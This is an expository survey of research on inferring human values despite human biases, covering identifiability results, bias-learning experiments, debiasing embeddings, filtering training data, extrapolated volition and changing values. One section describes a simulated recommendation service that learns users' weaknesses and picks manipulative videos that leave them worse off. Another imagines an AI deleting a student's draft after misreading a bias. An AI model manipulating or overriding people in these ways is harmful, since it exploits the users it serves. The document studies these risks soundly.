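| Cake | Takes what she wants most | Cake | Cake |
| Fruit | Takes what she wants least | Cake | Fruit |
| Nothing | Takes cake automatically | Cake | Neither |
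| Fruit, for her health | Gives in to temptation | Cake | Fruit |

More observations would not help. For any behaviour and any set of wants, there is a possible planner that ignores the wants and produces the behaviour, so the observer can never rule out any set of wants.

The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations that Solomonoff's ideal learner has built in. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the wants. Turning the rational Ana into the anti-rational one takes only two minus signs. If $-p$ is the planner that treats $R$ as $p$ would treat $-R$, then

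$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

and the two explanations are almost equally long. The explanation in which Ana wants nothing is also short, since it needs only a record of what she does and a few extra bits. The explanation most people would accept needs the same information about her behaviour, and also has to specify which of her habits are mistakes. If that takes 100 more bits, Solomonoff's learner would start by treating it as $2^{100}$ times less likely.

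The result about opposite wants holds for any programming language in which simple operations, such as adding a minus sign, have short programs. The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that judgments about what is rational vary between cultures and people, and that the order of questions can change a person's answers.

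People can still work out what others want because they share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. An AI would need assumptions like these too, and it can't get them from behaviour alone.

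People often write about their own mistakes, which can help separate their values from their biases. But writing is behaviour too, and it also has to be interpreted. If Ana writes, "I shouldn't have had that cake," she might mean it, mean the opposite, or be saying what her doctor wants to hear. It is reasonable to assume that people usually mean what they say about themselves, and this assumption makes an enormous amount of text useful. A system trained from scratch would need a similar assumption and would have much less evidence to apply it to.

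### Learning people's mistakes from data

An AI that assumes the wrong human bias can do worse than one that assumes none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, like the managers at the building firm. An AI that attributed the missed deadline to a weakness for short-term pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

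Shah and colleagues tried to learn the mistakes from data instead. Simulated agents moved around small grids in which some squares gave rewards and others gave penalties. Some agents stopped at a small reward on the way to a larger one, some saw only nearby rewards, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. A neural network learned how an agent planned, and the researchers used it to infer the agent's rewards from its moves. They then calculated how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards.

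| How the method modelled the agent's planning | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed good planning with random slips | 79.7% |
| Learned it from 7,000 examples with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned it with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. That version learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted, yet it was the best at predicting moves. When the agent was a perfect planner, this version predicted 72% of the moves on new grids, against 64% for the version that started from near-perfect planning.

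Learning the biases introduced errors because the neural network planned poorly. When the agent planned perfectly, an exact planning method recovered rewards worth 98% of the maximum, while the learned methods reached between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. However, the exact method scored only 9% when an otherwise perfect agent made random slips, so its advantage depended on having roughly the right model of the agent. The experiment also used only simulated agents, whose mistakes vary much less from task to task than real people's do.

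### The danger of knowing people's weaknesses

An AI that learns people's mistakes in order to correct for them could also exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong illustrate this with a simulated video service that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and earns a reward if the user watches to the end. Let $\Delta_R$ be how far the video is from what the user enjoys, and $\Delta_p$ how far its tricks, such as cliffhangers, are from the ones that work on this user. The chance that the user watches it all is

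$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

but the benefit to the user depends only on enjoyment, and is $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$. A good video with few tricks might have $\Delta_R^2 = 0.05$ and $\Delta_p^2 = 0.7$. The user would have a 47% chance of finishing it and would gain 5 points. A worse video with more effective tricks might have values of 0.15 and 0.1. The user would have a 78% chance of finishing it and would lose 5 points, because they could have done something better with the time. The service would pick the second video.

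In the simulation, a service that knew everything about its users got them to finish about 77% of its videos but left them about 2.4 points worse off on average. A service that always chose the video the user would like best got them to finish 46%, and its users gained about 3 points. Among the services that tried to maximise viewing, the one that at first knew only what users enjoyed did the least harm, but its choices got worse as it learned their weaknesses from what they watched.

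Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is better for an AI to learn values directly than to learn people's biases and deduce their values from those. But the service's goal matters at least as much, since the service that served its users well also knew everything about them. Their simulation is mainly a warning that an AI can use people's biases against them if it learns about those biases before it has a good goal.

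### Are some values themselves biases?

Ana's weakness for cake stops her from getting what she wants. Other faults may be in what people want or care about, such as a desire for revenge or a lack of concern for animals. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) discuss arguments meant to identify such faults by looking at where values came from.

In an example used to explain evolutionary debunking arguments, a person believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that they were given a pill designed to make them believe it. The belief could still be true (one species of baobab does grow there), but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments compare natural selection to the pill, because evolution favoured values that helped people's ancestors survive and have children, whether or not those values were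 right.

Some philosophers use this argument against particular values, such as the desire to punish, while others use it against all moral beliefs. The broader argument cannot separate values from biases, because it undermines kindness as much as prejudice. The narrower arguments are also hard to limit to biases. Dale and Saad describe an AI that rejects people's preference for their own species because it comes from tribal instincts. The AI might then reject special concern for friends and family for the same reason, although most people would call that a value. Many philosophers also dispute whether these arguments work.

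An AI trained from scratch could face a similar argument, because evolved and imperfect people would have written its reward function. Removing the argument from an AI's training data probably wouldn't work for long. Dale and Saad point out that its premises are scattered throughout large datasets, and that an AI might notice the gap and conclude that the argument must be strong.

One proposal is a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks that can act only when most or all of them agree. Its proponents would rather an AI changed its values too little than too much, since people could correct too small a change later. Researchers could test the parliament by giving its members false evidence that people think early death is bad only because of evolution, then asking them to vote on killing someone in return for a small budget increase. If the vote had to be unanimous, one refusal would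 prevent the killing.

If each of three members had a 10% chance of voting for it, and their errors were independent, all three would do so only once in 1,000 tests. But Dale and Saad's example uses three copies of GPT-4 with different further training. Copies of one model are likely to share errors, and if they always erred together, the chance of all three voting for it would still be 10%. The approach also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is not true when driving on a motorway.

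### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, proposed guiding AI by people's improved wishes instead of their present ones. According to LessWrong's summary of the same name, an AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act on the wishes they would come to share.

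This gives the right result in simple cases. A patient with a cold might ask for antibiotics because they want to get well and don't know that antibiotics have no effect on colds. If they knew, they would drop the request but still want to get well.

The main objection is that people's wishes might not converge, however much they learned. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would act only to the extent that most people would want the same things. For instance, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips. This restriction makes the proposal safer, but it may leave the AI with little guidance on questions that divide people.

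*Coherent extrapolated dreaming* also raises the difficulty that someone has to choose and justify the starting point and the process of improvement. A person may end up with different values depending on whether they first hear the arguments for a religion or those against it. The process also has to separate a person's ignorance from their values, which requires the normative assumptions that behaviour can't supply.

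### Putting a human bias in

Kawin Ethayarajh and two colleagues think that one human bias may be useful in training. People tend to overestimate small chances of extreme outcomes and underestimate the likelihood of ordinary ones. In prospect theory, a theory of how people make risky decisions, a common formula for the perceived chance of getting an outcome at least as good as a given one is

$$\Omega(a) = \frac{a^{\gamma}}{\left(a^{\gamma} + (1-a)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

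where $a$ is the real chance and $\gamma$ is usually between 0 and 1. With a typical $\gamma$ of 0.61, a 1% chance feels like about 5.5% and a 90% chance feels like about 71%.

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) applied this to the further training of language models. Developers can train a model on answers it has just written (online training) or on a fixed collection of answers from other sources (offline training), which is cheaper. Online training usually gives better results, and *Humanline* suggests that this is partly because online examples are closer to what people perceive the model as likely to write.

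Their method makes two changes to offline training. It regularly replaces the reference model, the copy used to measure how training changes the model, with a recent version of the model. It also limits how much the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token can influence training, by restricting that ratio to between about 0.22 and 4.5.

With these changes, offline training matched online training at following instructions. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* reports that the model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's about 25% of the time, up from about 15% with ordinary offline training. One version trained more than six times faster than its online equivalent. In mathematics, a model that collected new answers 1/64 as often scored about 59%, the same as with online training.

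The method seems to work, but these results are weak evidence that it works because of a human bias. Most of the improvement in following instructions came from updating the reference model. DeepSeek also did this when training R1-Zero, to give the model more freedom to explore. Liu and colleagues took the shape of the distortion from experiments with money and did not measure how people perceive a model's possible answers. They tested the method on instruction following and mathematics, not on moral values, and another language model judged the instruction-following answers.

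Matching people's perceptions is not always good for them. A \$3 lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning \$100 is worth \$1 on average, but if the chance feels like 5.5%, the ticket seems worth \$5.50. A financial adviser who judged the ticket by how it felt would recommend it. Liu and colleagues don't propose this, but the example shows why an AI that models a bias should not necessarily act on it.

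### Erasing bias from word embeddings

The most direct approach is to find the bias inside a trained system and delete it. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, tried this with word embeddings. They used pairs such as "he" and "she" to find a direction $\mathbf{g}$ that represents gender, then removed that direction from each word $\mathbf{w}$ that should be neutral:

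$$\mathbf{w}' = \mathbf{w} - (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{g})\,\mathbf{g}$$

If $\mathbf{g}$ has length 1, the new list of numbers for "nurse" is at right angles to the gender direction. After the method also adjusts "he" and "she" to differ only in gender, "nurse" is equally similar to both. The method does not change words such as "grandmother", because gender is part of their meaning. People have to decide which words those are, so the method depends on a normative assumption.

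Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that the bias remained in another form. They took the 500 words most associated with men and the 500 most associated with women in the original embeddings, and used a program to sort the edited versions into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and other jobs associated with women.

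The edit therefore kept most of the useful information but hid the bias more than it removed it. A hiring program that used the edited embeddings could still learn to treat the two groups of words differently. Removing every trace of the bias would be difficult because embeddings mix stereotypes with real facts, as Caliskan and colleagues found.

### Filtering or labelling the training text

Developers can also remove offensive text from the data before training. This makes a model less likely to write such text, but it also removes examples the model could use to learn to recognise it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on text with less offensive material were worse at recognising it.

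Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared filtering with several alternatives. The most successful was to keep the text but label it. An automatic scorer rated each passage, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. During pretraining, the model learned to predict

$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{label})$$

and when it was in use, they always gave it the "good" marker. This reduced unwanted text by up to a factor of ten while mostly preserving the model's abilities. It also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by correction.

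This fits the distinction between knowing about something and being guided by it quite well. The model learns what cruelty looks like and learns not to write that way when given the "good" marker. But anyone who can use the "bad" marker can still access that knowledge. These models were also very small by current standards.

Later work also suggests that some bad text is worth keeping. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from the notoriously offensive forum 4chan to the pretraining text. The resulting models represented offensiveness more distinctly, which made offensive output easier to suppress afterwards. Tice and colleagues' experiment added good examples, in the form of documents about well-behaved AI, instead of removing bad ones.

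All these methods depend on who or what decides which text is bad. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that automatic detectors were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were in African American English. A filter with that fault would remove some of the speech of the people it was meant to protect. Filtering and labelling will also miss a polite text whose author assumes that a nurse is a woman.

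### Treating what people say as evidence

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, proposed in his essay *Learning the prior* (2020) that people should judge explanations instead of giving an AI every answer. The AI would search for a written set of background assumptions, $Z$, that maximises

$$\log P_H(Z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, Z)$$

The first term measures how plausible people find the assumptions $Z$, and the second measures how well people who accepted them would predict the known answers $y_i$ to the questions $x_i$. People would then use the best $Z$ to answer new questions, and the AI would learn to imitate those answers. This method deliberately relies on human priors, rather than the network's inductive bias, to generalise.

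At the building firm, one $Z$ might say that teams led by women are slower, and another that teams with fewer workers are slower. A prejudiced manager might consider the first explanation three times as likely as the second. If the result of each informative job were twice as likely under the second explanation, the second would be ahead by four to three after two such jobs. Evidence can therefore overcome a prejudice, but if women always led the smaller teams, the records would fit both explanations equally well and the choice would depend on the manager's prejudice. A realistic $Z$ would also be far too long for anyone to read. Christiano suggests that AI assistants could help people check it, but those assistants would have to be trustworthy.

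Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain human statements without copying them (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025). It would build theories about the world and use Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each is.

In Silver's flat-Earth society, Scientist AI would try to infer why people say that the Earth is flat. If they are all repeating their teachers and would say it whatever the Earth's shape, their statements are not evidence either way. If a sailor's report of a ship's hull disappearing below the horizon is nine times as likely on a round Earth as on a flat one, that one report multiplies the odds of a round Earth by nine. The system could likewise treat a prejudiced remark as evidence about the speaker, not about the people it describes.

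This would be an excellent way to avoid inheriting factual errors, provided that the system judged correctly why people say things. Its effect on values is less clear, because a system could explain why people say "cruelty is wrong" without avoiding cruelty itself. Scientist AI is designed to have no goals of its own, so this may not matter while it only answers questions. But Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it to block another AI's action if the chance of harm is too high, and somebody would have to define harm and decide how much risk is acceptable. The 2025 paper is a research plan, so it doesn't show how well such a system would work.

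### Values that change over time

Even a perfect copy of today's values would include moral mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry that widely used AIs could reinforce those mistakes by teaching people's present values back to them. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the 13th to the 21st century and trained two language models for each century to represent the people of that time.

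ProgressGym sets three tasks for AI alignment methods: keeping up with changing values, predicting later values from earlier ones, and influencing a simulated society without holding back its moral development. A simple method follows each century's values as they appear, while others project the trend forward. If support for flogging had fallen from 80% to 60%, for example, a straight-line projection would give 40% next.

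Predicting the trend did not clearly help. With one training method, following each century scored 31.7 on the prediction task, and the more elaborate kind of extrapolation scored 30.1. With another, the best extrapolation method scored 29.5 and the best following method scored 23.3. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. Their historical models were built from Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, and did not reflect historical trends in values very well.

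The scoring also treats later values as better. In the early 20th century, support for eugenics was growing in many countries, so an AI that continued the trend in 1920 might have recommended more of it. Deciding which changes are progress requires a moral judgment that can't be made from the dates of the texts.

### Learning the world first and values later

The remaining possibility is to reverse the usual order. An AI would first learn about the world without human data, then learn values from a small number of human examples that people could choose carefully. It would avoid absorbing prejudices from huge collections of text.

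A small amount of data might be enough if the AI already had the right concepts. Picking one concept out of a million takes only about 20 yes-or-no answers if each answer rules out half of those that remain, because $2^{20}$ is just over a million. But some concepts are hard to tell apart. For example, what is good for people and what people approve of might lead to the same answer in 99% of cases. After 100 random examples, there would still be a 37% chance of not having seen one where they differ, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. And if the examples contained people's mistakes, more of them would fit what people approve of rather than what is good for them, as with the raters who misjudged honest answers.

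The AI would also need human-like concepts to choose from. AlphaZero developed such concepts in chess, but an AI might not develop them in other domains. It would need normative assumptions to interpret the examples, and its designers would need a way to make the chosen concept guide its actions. Gorman and Armstrong also argue that an AI should learn people's preferences before it becomes powerful, but this approach would give it knowledge and skill first.

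Researchers have shown parts of the process with simple goals. Dale and Saad mention a simulated robot that started with random behaviour and learned to do a backflip from about 1,000 human comparisons between pairs of attempts. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) came closer to the full sequence. Its simulated robots first sought out unfamiliar situations without human feedback, then learned tricks such as waving a leg from at most a few hundred comparisons.

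A backflip is much easier to specify than fairness, and these robots didn't have to deal with people. Wynn and colleagues came closer to teaching values when they trained agents to avoid immoral actions, but those agents got their concepts from language models already trained on human text. Nobody appears to have taught a value such as honesty or fairness to a system that had first learned about the world without any human data.
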